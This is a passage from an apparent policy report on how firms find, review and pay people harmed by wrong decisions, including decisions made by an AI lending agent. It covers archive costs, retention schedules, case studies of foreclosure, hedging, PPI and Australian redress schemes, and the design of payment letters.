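- 73 TB × 17.5 years = 1,277.5 TB, or about 1,280 TB

The 17.5 years match the period the car finance scheme covers. In 2025 Amazon listed its cheapest archive storage at about $1 per terabyte a month, so £1 is a cautious round figure for a British firm. At that price, the full archive costs about £15,000 a year, and keeping one day's record of a million decisions for 17.5 years costs £42.

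Getting files back from a cheap archive can take a day or two, and moving them out of the cloud costs far more than a month's storage. Amazon also charged about 5 cents per thousand files written to that archive. Writing a million separate files a day would have cost roughly $18,000 a year, more than storing them, so the firm should bundle many records into each file and keep an index.

The other figures in this budget are invented, but they give an idea of the proportions once the archive is full:

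| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Storage for one copy | £15,000 |
| A second copy with another company | £15,000 |
| One search of the whole archive every five years, at £50 per terabyte | £13,000 |
| Security, including key storage, access monitoring and an outside test | £60,000 |
| Two staff, at £500 a day for 220 days | £220,000 |
| Total | £323,000 |

That is less than a tenth of a penny per decision, and about a tenth of it is for storage. The FCA's estimates imply a cost of £132 per agreement for running the car finance scheme. At that rate, reviewing about 2,450 decisions would cost as much as keeping the archive for a year.

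Deleting in tiers would save the firm very little money, so the reason to delete the full text is to protect the people mentioned in it. If the firm kept the full text for six years and a 4 KB core record for 20 years, it would need about 467 TB, and storing one copy would cost roughly £10,000 a year less.

The hardship lender makes only 30,000 decisions a year. Even if scanned statements brought each record to 5 MB, 20 years of records would take up 3 TB and cost £36 a year to store. The lender would spend mainly on security and on staff to look after the archive.

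### A schedule for the hardship agent

The lender should count the retention period for the full text from the end of the loan. A wrongful refusal can keep causing fees and missed payments for years, and a borrower in England or Wales generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, or longer if the lender deliberately concealed the relevant facts.

| Part of the record | How long to keep it | What happens then |
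|---|---|---|
| Timing and error data for engineers, without borrowers' details | 12 months | Delete |
| Full text: the request, bank statements, model inputs and outputs, tool responses and letter | Six years after the loan ends; after the first two years from the decision, only complaint handlers and reviewers may open it | Destroy the key and keep the hashes |
| Core record: outcome, dates, versions, run links, every income and cost figure, available plans, later fees and credit file entries | 20 years from the decision, under a code | Delete |
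| Link table and latest contact details | As long as the core record, with an outside custodian | Destroy with the core record |
| Notes in the agent's live memory | 12 months, with a copy in the full text | Delete from memory |
| Policies, instructions, search software and tool code | Until the last core record that relies on them expires | Delete or keep, since they should contain no personal data |
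| Enquiries and abandoned applications with a name | Three years | Keep monthly totals by topic |
| Hashes, and a log of what the lender deleted and under which rule | As long as the core record | Delete |

A legal hold overrides every period in the table. The model's weights aren't in it because access to them depends on the supplier's contract.

If the loan in H-31882 ends in March 2028, the lender would destroy the bank statements in March 2034 and the core record in October 2045. Between those dates, a reviewer could still discover that the agent had ignored £480 of disability benefit, find the borrower and pay them. But if the statement reader had misread the amount, the core record would contain the wrong figure and the reviewer would have no statements to check it against.

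The lender should therefore look for mistakes before each batch of full text expires. It could have someone review a random sample of 300 of the year's expiring decisions from scratch, and delay deleting the whole batch if the reviewer finds a fault. This would miss rare errors, but it would give borrowers one more chance of a remedy while the best evidence still exists.

The 20-year period is the hardest entry to defend. It is based on how far back the car finance scheme goes, and most faults will come to light much sooner. A data protection regulator might reasonably find it too long, even for coded figures with the names held elsewhere. The lender should write down its reasons, review the period every few years, and shorten it if old core records never prove useful. If it has to settle for 12 years, it should apply that limit to both the link table and the core record, since coded records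 without names would let it measure the harm but not repair it.

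## Choosing between reviewing each case and paying by formula

Once a firm has found the people affected, it can either have someone review every file and work out what each person lost, or sort people by a few recorded facts and pay each group a set amount. American regulators began with individual review in 2011 and switched to set payments less than two years later. British regulators kept to individual review in a similar exercise and ran into different problems.

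### What each method costs

Suppose a firm handled 100,000 people's cases. Its error cost 5% of these people £800 each and did the others no harm. The firm owes £4 million, but it doesn't yet know which 5,000 people to pay.

| Method | Cost of review | Paid to customers | What a harmed person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review each case by hand, at £150 | £15 million | £4 million | £800 |
| Pay everyone £40 | None | £4 million | £40 |
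| Pay everyone £800 | None | £80 million | £800 |
| Review each case from good records, at £2 | £0.2 million | £4 million | £800 |

These figures leave out reviewers' mistakes and the cost of sending the money.

If a firm shares the right total equally among everyone, the fraction of their loss that each harmed person recovers equals the fraction of people who were harmed, which here is one-twentieth. Even if the firm added the £15 million it would have spent on reviewers and shared out the whole £19 million, everyone would get £190, and the 5,000 would still recover less than a quarter of what they lost.

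Paying everyone in full costs less than a review only when

c > (1 − h) × L

c is the cost of reviewing one case, h is the share of people harmed, and L is the loss to each of them. The right-hand side is the average overpayment per person. With a £150 review and an £800 loss, the inequality holds only if h is above 81%.

Good records make this choice much easier. If reviewing a case costs £2, the firm saves £14.8 million on the review, enough to run the archive budgeted in the previous section for about 45 years.

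### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In September 2010, American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and carry out foreclosures, faced allegations that their staff had signed court papers without checking them. Regulators inspected the largest servicers and found serious weaknesses. In April 2011 the regulators issued orders against 14 servicers, and the Federal Reserve added two more by April 2012. Each servicer had to hire a consultant to find borrowers who had lost money through its mistakes in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible.

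The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the consultants' work in *Foreclosure Review* (2013) and on the payments that replaced that work in *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

Files reached the consultants in two ways. Borrowers could ask for a review, and about 500,000 did. The regulators extended the deadline three times, and the number of requests grew by 44% in the last month. The consultants also selected about 300,000 files themselves. They took every file in some high-risk groups, such as borrowers legally protected because of military service, and drew samples from others.

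A single file could hold more than 2,000 pages. One consultant wrote about 2,600 test questions for checking files, and another wrote 16,000. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that a full review took an average of 44 hours at four of the servicers the Federal Reserve supervised, excluding the time needed to assemble the file.

The rules also changed while the work was under way. Between May 2011 and October 2012, the regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance. Consultants told GAO that the changes forced them to write new questions, retrain staff and redo files. Some terms stayed vague. For instance, the consultants used different benchmarks to decide whether a fee was "reasonable" and "customary".

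By August 2012 the consultants had billed $1.7 billion, more than the roughly $1.2 billion the OCC expected the whole exercise to pay borrowers. By the end of that year they had finished about 114,000 files, or 14% of those selected. That is roughly $15,000 per finished file, though some of the money had gone into files still in progress.

### Samples that answered different questions

The regulators wanted the consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar borrowers alike, but the sampling plans made both hard to do.

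The guidance set a margin of error of 3% and a confidence level of 95%, but it didn't specify an expected error rate, which also affects sample size. GAO found that consultants assumed no errors in eight of the 14 original reviews, a 3% error rate in three, and a 10% error rate in three. As a result, some consultants drew about 100 loans from a category and others about 370. One consultant planned to look further after finding a single error, while another planned to do so only after finding five. Two borrowers with the same complaint could therefore have had different chances of a second look, depending on the statistical formula their servicer's consultant had chosen.

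The regulators also had no way to tell when a consultant had done enough. Federal Reserve staff expected sampling to continue until it turned up no more errors. But many errors can remain even when a sample is clean, as the earlier example of 300 clean files showed. GAO suggested a baseline sample, drawn at random from all of a servicer's eligible borrowers. If the baseline implied 10,000 harmed borrowers and the consultant had found 4,000, the regulator would know that the search had to continue. Most consultants did draw such a sample, but the sizes ranged from about 100 to about 6,500 loans, and nobody had designed the samples to be compared.

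The consultants later told the Federal Reserve that they would have liked a pilot at each servicer, a standard set of tests to adapt, and one law firm to advise them all. They also reported that servicers and their lawyers had not consistently kept some critical documents. Some of the errors they had counted were missing documents that a servicer might later have found.

### The decision to stop

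In January 2013 the regulators agreed with 13 of the 16 servicers to end the reviews, and two more servicers followed that summer. The 15 companies agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of nearly $900 each, and to provide another $6 billion in help such as easier loan terms. Only OneWest, with 192,000 eligible borrowers, continued its review.

The $3.9 billion figure came from negotiation and had little evidence behind it. The OCC estimated that finishing the reviews would cost the servicers about $2.9 billion, including $859 million they had set aside for redress. It also estimated that redress would come to $1.2 billion if 6.5% of borrowers had suffered financial harm, the rate found in the files finished by then. The Federal Reserve gives a lower rate of 4.5% for the 13 servicers that settled first.

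Neither rate was a reliable estimate for 4.4 million people. None of the consultants for the first servicers to settle had finished reviewing their sampled files, and some had started with borrowers' requests while others had started with samples. The rate at individual servicers ranged from zero to 23.9%. The OCC also assumed that every servicer's borrowers fell into the payment categories in the same proportions as one large servicer's.

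GAO criticised the OCC for not testing these assumptions, and then tested them itself. At the highest error rate of any servicer, redress would have been $3.7 billion, still less than the settlement. But if the reviews had taken another two years, as the OCC thought possible, fees and reserves would have cost the servicers $5.4 billion. The settlement therefore probably gave borrowers as a group more than the reviews would have, and it may also have cost the servicers less than continuing the reviews.

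### How the payment categories worked

The regulators drew up 11 categories and ranked them by how serious an error in each would be. A servicer tested each borrower against the top category, then the next, and stopped at the first match. It generally had to use data already in its computers, and staff couldn't open a file to make a judgement. Payments ran from $300 to $125,000. About 1,200 people got the highest payment, and the law on military service protected nearly all of them. Borrowers who had asked for a review generally got double.

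Most of the categories describe what happened to a borrower without establishing whether the servicer did anything wrong. One category, which held more than a fifth of all borrowers, included everyone whose request for easier loan terms the servicer had refused, for whatever reason. Borrowers it had wrongly refused got the same amount as those it had rightly refused, if their circumstances otherwise matched. The hardship lender would be doing much the same if it paid an equal sum to all 18,000 people its agent had turned down.

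Even this simple sorting needed data that some servicers lacked. At least five of the first 13 couldn't place some borrowers properly. One had to stop sorting about 74% of its borrowers and leave them in higher categories than full data might have justified. The regulators told servicers to use the highest category that they couldn't rule out, which was fair to each borrower but took money from a fixed pot. GAO shows the effect on one hypothetical borrower, a member of the armed forces who lost a home but suffered no breach of the military protections:

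| Servicer | What it did | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paid everyone entitled to military protection, without checking for a breach | $125,000 |
| B | Had a consultant rule out a breach, then tested the borrower against every category | $300 |
| C | Had a consultant rule out a breach, then stopped where its data became unreliable | $3,000 |

### Whether stopping was right

The regulators argued that borrowers had waited long enough. The reviews were projected to finish between the end of 2013 and late 2016, and these people had been in foreclosure since 2009 or 2010. Under the settlement, nearly nine in ten of the cheques for borrowers at the first 13 servicers went out in April 2013. The finished files had not shown widespread financial harm, and the money would go to borrowers instead of consultants. Borrowers could accept payment without giving up the right to sue.

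But the faster process probably left the people with the strongest claims worse off. In most categories, borrowers who hadn't asked for a review got less than they would have received if a review had found an error. The right to sue is also worth less to someone who doesn't know what went wrong, which the review was supposed to establish. The $6 billion of other help may have added little, because most servicers GAO interviewed expected to provide it through their normal level of activity.

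Some of those GAO consulted also complained about secrecy and wanted to know much more about how the reviews worked. The regulators later published little about how they had decided what each borrower would receive, so a borrower with a $300 cheque couldn't tell whether anyone had found a mistake in their case.

By the end of 2012, stopping was probably the better of two bad options. The regulators could have avoided that choice by testing the review on a few hundred files before ordering it in full. They would have discovered the 44 hours and the missing documents for a small fraction of $1.7 billion.

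### The British review of hedging products

From 2001, British banks sold small businesses interest rate hedging products, contracts meant to protect them if the interest on their loans rose. When rates collapsed in 2008, many businesses were left paying far more than the market rate and faced a large charge if they ended the contract early. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced the following year, persuaded nine banks to review the sales.

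*Lessons Learned Review* (Swift, 2021), the report of an independent inquiry, describes how the scheme worked. For each sale, the bank decided whether it had broken the rules, what the customer would have done if it had followed them, and what it owed. An outside firm, one of the "skilled persons" described earlier, then approved or rejected the decision, and the bank could not send an offer without the firm's approval.

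The scheme began with a pilot of between 10 and 50 cases at each of the four largest banks, and more than 90% of those sales broke the rules. Excluding the most complex product, which had its own route to redress, the banks eventually assessed 16,570 eligible sales and found a similar rate of 91%.

By the end of September 2016, customers had accepted offers worth about £2.2 billion on 13,936 sales. That averages almost £158,000 a sale, far more than the average foreclosure payment. Losses of that size can justify many hours of review, especially since a flat payment would have covered only a small part of some businesses' losses.

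Swift concludes that the scheme was fair overall to the customers it covered, but the banks excluded 10,577 of the 30,784 sales, about a third, because the customer was "sophisticated". They decided this mainly by tests of turnover, assets, staff and the size of the contract. The FSA had first proposed to cover all the small customers that its rules protected, but it agreed to the exclusion after some banks asked for it. Swift could find no explanation for the change. A bank could argue that a small customer understood the product, but a customer classed as sophisticated by the size tests couldn't argue that it didn't. Careful review of each case therefore couldn't help the customers whom this crude formula had already excluded.

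The FCA (2021) admitted failings in process, governance and record keeping, but defended the exclusion as a way to get money quickly to the most vulnerable businesses. It also doubted that the banks would have agreed to a wider scheme. It will not require further redress for hedging customers (FCA).

Individual review didn't guarantee equal treatment either. The banks had to judge what each customer would have bought if the sale had been proper, and skilled persons working for the same bank reached different conclusions on equivalent facts until the FCA stepped in. The share of customers who got a full refund varied between banks. Swift couldn't conclude that customers of different banks had been treated consistently, and a member of the FCA's staff thought such a subjective method made differences inevitable. The reviews were also slow. The FSA had expected them to take a year at most, but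 most offers weren't complete until the autumn of 2015.

A formula worked well in one part of the scheme. The banks added simple interest of 8% a year to refunds to cover the ordinary cost of being without the money, and that came to £463 million. Customers could claim for losses beyond this, such as profits they had missed because the payments left them short of cash, but these claims needed individual proof and produced only £46 million. At HSBC, lawyers spent an average of 21 hours reviewing each claim, and the bank rejected 77% of them in full. Keeping the individual route open was still worthwhile, because a few customers won large sums that they could never have afforded to pursue in court.

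### Who the reviewer works for

In both exercises, the firm under review chose the reviewer, subject to the regulator's approval, and paid for the work. The Federal Reserve barred consultants from assessing their own earlier work, and in May 2012 the OCC dismissed one over concerns about its independence. In Britain, some banks had a second skilled person for customers with whom the first had a conflict of interest. These checks deal with past connections, but they can't remove a reviewer's wish to be hired again or the attraction of a long job paid by the hour.

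Swift was more troubled that the banks decided first. The FSA had originally meant the skilled persons to make the decisions, but it gave that job to the banks shortly before it announced the scheme. A reviewer who asks whether the bank's answer is acceptable may approve one that it wouldn't have reached itself. One skilled person told Swift that in disputes over further losses they were arguing with the bank "with no-one to act as arbiter". Customers couldn't appeal to an independent body within the scheme, and the Court of Appeal held that they couldn't challenge a skilled person through judicial review.

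The inquiry into the scheme, which the FCA's own non-executive directors had commissioned, raised a similar question. According to Credit Strategy's *Report into interest rate swaps scandal watered down after FCA pressure*, The Times reported that Swift had found that excluding thousands of firms breached the regulator's mandate, and that this finding was removed before publication because the FCA objected. British inquiries commonly let people respond to criticism before it is published, but the result is harder to trust when the body responding also ordered the report.

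The hardship lender can reduce these problems cheaply. It can have the outside reviewer decide a random set of cases before seeing the lender's answers, and it can give every reviewer the same 50 files, unmarked among their other work, and compare the results. If one reviewer upholds 30 and another upholds 12, the lender has to settle the rule before either continues. A borrower who disagrees with the outcome should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision and whom the lender can't overrule.

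### Using AI to review the cases

An AI reviewer could shorten the 44-hour review, since it could read a 2,000-page file in minutes. But it couldn't supply documents that nobody had kept, and it would be making thousands of new decisions about people whom an AI agent may already have harmed.

Khatchadourian's tests showed that an agent may also decide the same case differently on another attempt. Even a consistent model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the lender also has to measure accuracy. It has to use its own files for this, because a score from another kind of document may not apply to them.

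It also has to choose the right measure. In the example of 100,000 cases, a reviewer that cleared everyone would be right 95% of the time and find nobody. The lender needs to know what share of the harmed people the AI finds, and how many others it flags by mistake. Suppose the AI reads every case at £2, finds 90% of the harmed and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
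| Flagged | 4,500 | 2,850 | 7,350 |
| Cleared | 500 | 92,150 | 92,650 |

If people then check everyone the AI flagged, at £150 a case, the review costs about £1.3 million in all. That is far less than £15 million, but 500 people would lose £800 each without knowing it.

A human-checked sample can reveal them. If people review 3,000 of the cleared cases, chosen at random, they should find about 16 in which someone was harmed. The lender could then estimate that the AI had missed between about 280 and 800 people in total. The sample adds £450,000 to the cost. The 16 files are its most valuable result, because if most of them have something in common, such as a benefit that appears under an abbreviation, the lender can correct the AI's instructions and run every case again. As with any check on exclusions, the reviewers mustn't see the original answer.

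A reviewer built on the same model as the original agent deserves particular suspicion. If the fault was in the Income Guide, a reviewer with the corrected guide may well catch it. But if the guide was right and the model failed to recognise disability benefit in certain bank statements, the same model would probably fail on them again, and the lender might take the agreement between reviewer and agent as confirmation that the original decisions were correct.

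Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the 5,000 harmed people. Together they will miss only about 50 people if their mistakes are unrelated, but 500 if they make the same mistakes, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Using a model from another supplier may help, but it doesn't prove that the mistakes are unrelated, because the two models may share training material and would be reading the same instructions.

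The lender can test for shared mistakes with a set of harmed cases that people have confirmed. If the set has 200 cases and each AI misses 20, unrelated mistakes would overlap in about two cases. An overlap of 15 would show that the two AIs tend to miss the same kinds of cases. The lender should also test the original agent this way, since the most dangerous overlap is between the reviewer and the system it is reviewing.

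The Federal Reserve's rule against consultants assessing their own work is a good guide here too. The team that built the hardship agent shouldn't write the AI reviewer's instructions or choose its test cases. The lender should keep a full decision record for the reviewer, as for any other agent, because someone may later need to check its decisions. Until the samples show a very low rate of missed cases, the lender could sensibly use the reviewer to add people to the redress list and sort the remaining cases for human review. Any borrower whose case it clears should still be able to ask for a human review.

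### When to use each method

An organisation should run a pilot before choosing between the two. Reviewing 300 random cases by hand at £150 each would cost £45,000 and show how long a case takes, which records are missing and roughly how many people were harmed. In the example, the pilot should find about 15 harmed people, which would put the true rate between 3% and 8%. Even this wide range would be enough to rule out paying everyone £800.

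| What the pilot shows | Method |
|---|---|
| Stored facts settle both the harm and the amount | Calculate each person's redress by computer and check a sample by hand |
| The answer depends on judgement, and the loss is large next to the cost of review | Have a person review each case |
| Nearly everyone was harmed, by similar amounts | Pay everyone the full typical loss, without testing for harm |
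| Review would cost more than the likely loss, and the records can't show who was harmed | Pay by formula, using the narrowest groups the data allow |
| Part of the loss is routine and part is unusual | Pay the routine part by formula at once, and review the rest on request |

The fourth row is the hardest to justify, because a formula will underpay the harmed people whenever they are a minority of their group. A firm shouldn't be able to qualify for it by keeping poor records and then pointing to the cost of review. The car finance rule that fills some gaps with default values has the same weakness. If the firm lost the evidence, it should pay everyone in the group close to the full loss, even if many of them were unharmed, and leave them free to claim more.

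Most large look-backs will need both methods. Suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 cases can be settled from good records and the other 5,000 depend on judgement. Testing all 100,000 costs £200,000, and reviewing the 5,000 by hand costs another £750,000. For the hardship lender, cases like H-31882 would be settled by calculation, and a person would review Ruth's case, using the re-runs as evidence.

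The firm should also decide in advance when it will reconsider its choice, for example by setting and publishing a date and a spending limit. If it must switch from review to formula, it should first pay in full everyone whose harm the reviewers have already confirmed, then let the others choose between the formula payment now and an individual decision later.

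## Contacting and paying the people affected

Once the hardship lender has worked out what it owes each borrower, it has to reach them, explain the mistake and pay them. British firms paid over £38 billion to people who had bought payment protection insurance (PPI), but they probably still missed many people they owed, because they mostly waited for customers to complain.

### How PPI redress came to depend on complaints

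Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan or credit card payments if they fell ill or lost their job. Firms sold it in large volumes from about 1990 to 2009, sometimes to people who could never have claimed on it. Many buyers didn't know they had it. In research for the FCA's *Rules and guidance on payment protection insurance complaints* (2015), only 36% of people who had held a policy said they had always known about it.

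In 2010 the FSA, then the regulator, decided against making firms review all their past sales. It chose to rely on complaints because it expected this to be quicker and more proportionate. Banks challenged its rules on handling those complaints and lost in court in April 2011.

The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* shows that firms paid £6.3 billion in 2012, the peak year, and about £4.4 billion in 2019. The total had reached £38.3 billion by the end of that year. The final total is higher, because firms were still paying when the FCA stopped updating the figures in 2020.

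A complaints system pays only people who complain. Among policyholders who meant to complain but hadn't, 40% said they lacked the time or energy, and 30% still needed to check whether they had held a policy. Some interviewees feared that complaining would damage their relationship with their lender. But not everyone who stayed silent had lost out. Of those with no plans to complain, 35% said their main reason was having no concerns about the policy.

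Customers who did complain often got the wrong answer. In late 2011 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms for free, overturned 88% of the PPI decisions it considered. The rate was still 56% in late 2013. In 2014, the FCA reported that firms would reopen more than 2.5 million complaints they might have wrongly rejected or underpaid. Only about a quarter of customers whose complaints were rejected had gone to the ombudsman, so most of the others would have had no second chance without the reopening. The FCA later fined Lloyds £117 million and Clydesdale Bank £21 million for handling complaints unfairly.

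Many customers also paid part of their redress, typically 25% to 33%, to claims management companies. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) estimates that these companies took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion that firms paid between April 2011 and November 2015. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that customers used the companies as often for a first complaint as for an appeal to the ombudsman. Firms told the FCA that claims companies brought 41% of complaints in 2012 and 47% in 2014. If the companies brought 45% of complaints and charged 28%, they would have taken about £2.8 billion.

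Wired-Gov's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the money the companies took "a failure of the system of regulation and redress". But the companies also prompted some people to claim who would otherwise have received nothing. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, put much of the blame on banks for failing to contact their customers.

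The system was also expensive to run. The ombudsman's staff tripled to 3,511, and its average cost per case ranged from £430 to £720 between 2011 and 2015. By November 2015, about 39,300 PPI cases had been with the ombudsman for more than two years. Firms spent money searching for policies that had never existed, and some searched so badly that they missed real ones until the ombudsman made them look again.

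### What happened when firms wrote first

From 2013 the large firms also wrote to customers who hadn't complained but whose sales looked especially bad. By late 2015 they had sent 4.8 million letters and received 1.6 million complaints in reply, a response rate of 33%. They upheld 97% of these, compared with 75% of other complaints, and paid £3.1 billion, or about £2,000 for each upheld complaint.

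The letters were well targeted, but about 3.2 million of them produced no complaint. If firms owed £2,000 each to even half of the customers who didn't complain, £3.2 billion was left unpaid. Some of these customers may have claimed later, and people who had lost money were probably more likely to reply, so the true figure could be much lower.

The formula in the previous section shows when reviewing such replies is worth the money. If 97% of people are owed £2,000 each and a review costs more than £60, paying everyone in full costs less than reviewing every case. Firms eventually did something similar in 2019, when they were swamped with work. They stopped investigating some groups of complaints with very high success rates and paid everyone in those groups.

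### The deadline

The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for new complaints and ran a two-year advertising campaign before it, which cost 18 firms £42.2 million. By the end, 71% of its target audience knew about the deadline, according to the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020).

Firms received or created over 12.6 million complaints during the campaign, more than twice as many as in the previous two years, and paid about £9.1 billion. Claims companies had brought 55% of complaints before the campaign, but in the final 14 months 55% of complainants complained for themselves. The FCA can't say how much of this the campaign caused, because its specialists couldn't separate the effect of its advertising from that of the claims companies' advertising.

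A court ruling had also given people a new reason to complain. In 2014 the Supreme Court found that a lender had treated a customer unfairly by not disclosing that commission made up 71.8% of the price of her PPI. The FCA proposed that firms refund the part of such commissions above 50% of the price, with interest. During the campaign, firms wrote to people whose earlier complaints they had rejected, inviting them to complain about commission. About 27% of the 160,000 people in the second mailing responded.

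In the last month, firms received 1.4 million complaints and 16.9 million enquiries from people, or companies acting for them, asking whether they had ever had payment protection insurance (PPI). Claims companies had sent 92% of the enquiries received since July 2018, mostly in bulk spreadsheets. Some enquiries were sent without proper authority from the customer, and some concerned people who had never dealt with the firm. Only about one enquiry in six turned up a policy. Firms that normally answered complaints within eight weeks expected to need until summer 2020.

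Because of the rush, people who enquired just before the deadline could have received an answer too late to complain. Most firms prevented this by automatically turning an enquiry into a complaint if they found a policy, which led to 1.1 million complaints in the three months after the deadline.

### Australia's rule about missing records

Australian financial advisers charged many clients a yearly fee for reviews of their finances that never took place. ASIC's first guide to redress, from 2016, mainly covered these "fees for no service" and poor advice (ASIC). Its 2022 guide extended the approach to the whole industry.

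The available totals cover redress for all kinds of failure. *ASIC review identifies licensees’ remediation problems* (Dew, 2023) reports that ASIC oversaw more than A$7 billion of redress to an estimated 8.4 million people over seven years. A year earlier, according to *ASIC updates remediation guidance as $1.6bn yet to be paid* (Griffiths, 2022), nearly three million people were still waiting for A$1.6 billion, which works out to about A$530 each.

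In cases of fees for no service, a firm's accounts show every fee, but there may be no record of a review unless the adviser wrote a note. Suppose a client paid A$1,000 a year for an annual review over six years, and the file contains notes of three reviews. The client gets nothing if the firm assumes that the other three took place, and A$3,000 if it assumes that they didn't. In the second case, the firm may be refunding fees for reviews that took place but weren't noted.

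Money Management quotes the principle ASIC proposed for such cases: "the consumer should not be disadvantaged by your lack of data or information." Firms may use assumptions to fill gaps or save time, but the assumptions should favour the customer, and firms should test them. Firms can work out how much to pay this way, but they can't use assumptions to fill in a missing name or address.

The 2022 guide also extended the period that firms must review. Under the old guide, they generally had to go back only seven years. Now they must go back to when the failure first caused a loss, though a firm can stop where its records run out if it can't make reasonable assumptions about earlier years (King & Wood Mallesons' *New regulatory guidance on consumer remediation*). A firm can therefore still benefit from a gap in its records, but less than before.

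ASIC also cut the threshold for small payments from A$20 to A$5. A firm can give a sum under A$5 to charity only if it owes the money to a former customer and has no current payment details for them. ASIC still found policies that could deny such sums to people whose details the firm had, according to FX News Group's *ASIC urges licensees to improve remediation procedures*.

Under ASIC's draft guide, a firm that couldn't find some of the people affected was to try a government scheme for unclaimed money first and otherwise make a "residual" payment (Bright Law, *ASIC consults on consumer remediation draft guidance*). Either way, ASIC expects the firm not to profit from its failure.

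### Automatic payment, opt-out and opt-in

Under an opt-in scheme, the hardship lender invites borrowers to claim and pays those who reply. Under an opt-out scheme, it tells borrowers what it will pay and when, then pays unless they object. It can also pay automatically, without notice.

The PPI mailings suggest that many people who are owed money may not reply to an invitation. If the lender owed money to 3,000 borrowers and a third replied, 2,000 would go unpaid. Irish mortgage lenders had to identify and pay affected customers themselves, and only 2% of accounts were still waiting in May 2019. The comparison isn't exact, because the Irish payments were larger and mortgage customers are easier to trace. The FCA's assumption that 75% will receive car finance redress falls between the PPI and Irish rates.

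| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 27% and 33% in the two PPI mailings | Depends mainly on current contact and payment details | Depends mainly on current payment details |
| Mistaken payments | The borrower can correct the facts before payment | The same, if they read the notice | The lender learns of a mistake afterwards |
| Fraud | Impostors and unauthorised claims | Someone may ask to redirect the money | The account may belong to someone else |
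| Finality | The borrower can agree to settle | Silence is weak evidence of agreement | No agreement |

The hardship lender should make most payments automatically unless the borrower opts out. It already knows whom it harmed, so requiring a claim form would mostly exclude people who don't read their post. But a payment without warning might be absorbed by an overdraft, reach an account that a former partner controls, or push someone's savings above the limit for a means-tested benefit. At least 30 days' notice gives the borrower time to choose another account.

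Opt-out payments can't guarantee the lender that a case is closed. A borrower who says nothing hasn't given up the right to claim more, so the lender should treat the payment as a minimum and deduct it from any later award. PPI customers, for example, could still go to court after the deadline. A deadline for objections may be reasonable, but the lender has little excuse for limiting the time to claim money it knows it owes.

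### Reaching one borrower

The letter should let the borrower recognise the decision and check the lender's account of it. For H-31882, it might read:

> On 9 October 2025 you asked to pay less and we refused. We made a mistake. We counted your wages of £620 a month but left out your disability benefit of £480. You could have afforded our £90 plan. We will pay you £263.50 on 1 March 2027 and remove the default from your credit file. You don't need to do anything or use a claims company.

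A second page would show the calculation and explain how to object. The lender shouldn't ask for a password or include a payment link, because fraudsters will copy the message. A borrower who doubts the message can ring the number on an old statement. Before paying, the lender should check that the name on the bank account still matches the borrower's and confirm any change of account through a contact method it already had on file.

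All of these borrowers receive disability benefit, so some will need large print, simpler wording, sign language or a phone call. PPI firms trained staff to ask every caller about such needs, and some measured whether customers who needed extra help were more likely to drop out. The hardship lender should do the same, and ring people who start an objection but don't finish it.

If a letter comes back or nobody replies, the lender can try email, text and phone, and then ask a credit reference agency for a newer address. ASIC warned in its review that a fixed number of attempts may not be enough. The length of the search should depend on the amount owed and the harm done, so somebody who lost a car deserves a longer search than somebody due £12. The lender should correct the person's credit file at once, because it doesn't need a reply to do so.

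An objection about the amount shouldn't delay payment of the part that nobody disputes. If the borrower says the refusal also made them lose a job, the lender can pay the £263.50 on time and have someone new to the case consider the rest.

If the borrower has died, the money belongs to their estate. PPI firms received 680,000 submissions on behalf of people who had died and checked each one for a policy. The Official Receiver, who handles bankruptcies in England and Wales, also sent firms the names of many people who had gone bankrupt. A bankrupt borrower's creditors may have a claim to the money, so the lender needs to establish who is entitled to it before paying.

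### Harm that money does not undo

The refusal in H-31882 may have had effects well beyond the loan account. For example, the lender may later have reported a default and sent the debt to a collection company, and its credit-scoring system may have copied the income of £620.

| Recorded action | Correction | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Default sent to two credit reference agencies | Correct the loan ledger, then have both agencies delete the default | Other lenders may have refused credit or charged more |
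| Debt sent to a collection company | Recall it and have the company correct its file | The company may have passed the details on |
| Income copied into the credit-scoring system | Replace it with £1,100 and calculate the score again | Decisions based on the old score need their own review |
| Note N-88 saved in the agent's memory | Mark it as wrong and stop agents reading it | Later decisions that used it need their own review |

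Lenders usually update credit reference agencies every month, so if the lender deletes the default at the agencies before correcting its own ledger, the next update may put it back.

The lender can make these corrections only if the record of outside contacts described earlier covers its other systems as well as the agent. Each entry should also include instructions for reversing the action. After making a correction, the lender should add the recipient's confirmation to the entry and ask the recipient where else the information went. The GDPR generally requires a firm to tell recipients when it corrects personal data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

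Some consequences happen outside any system the lender can search. A landlord may have turned the borrower down after seeing the default. Credit files usually list the organisations that have looked at them, so the lender can offer the borrower a letter to send to those that saw the mistake, though the lender can't make them reconsider.

A repossessed car may still be at auction when the lender discovers the error, and a record of where the car went could be enough to get it back. Once somebody else has bought it, the lender can pay for a similar car, the cost of travelling without one, and perhaps lost wages. A lost home is harder to make up for, because a family may have moved away from its work and schools. Having a person check the original decision before any repossession does more for these borrowers than anything the lender can do afterwards.

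### A record of the redress itself

The redress calculation is another decision that may turn out to be wrong, as the FCA's mistake in sorting car loans showed. The lender therefore needs a record of each payment that is as complete as its record of the refusal. For H-31882, it might hold:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Links | Payment P-118; decision H-31882; borrower 20417; loan 7750 |
| Code version | Redress calculator v2.3, with a working copy |
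| Data | Ledger as it stood on 4 January 2027: six late fees of £25, charged on the first of each month from November 2025 to April 2026 |
| Assumptions | The borrower would have accepted the £90 plan; no deduction for the extra interest a longer plan would have cost |
| Result | £150 in fees, £13.50 in interest and £100 for distress, total £263.50 |
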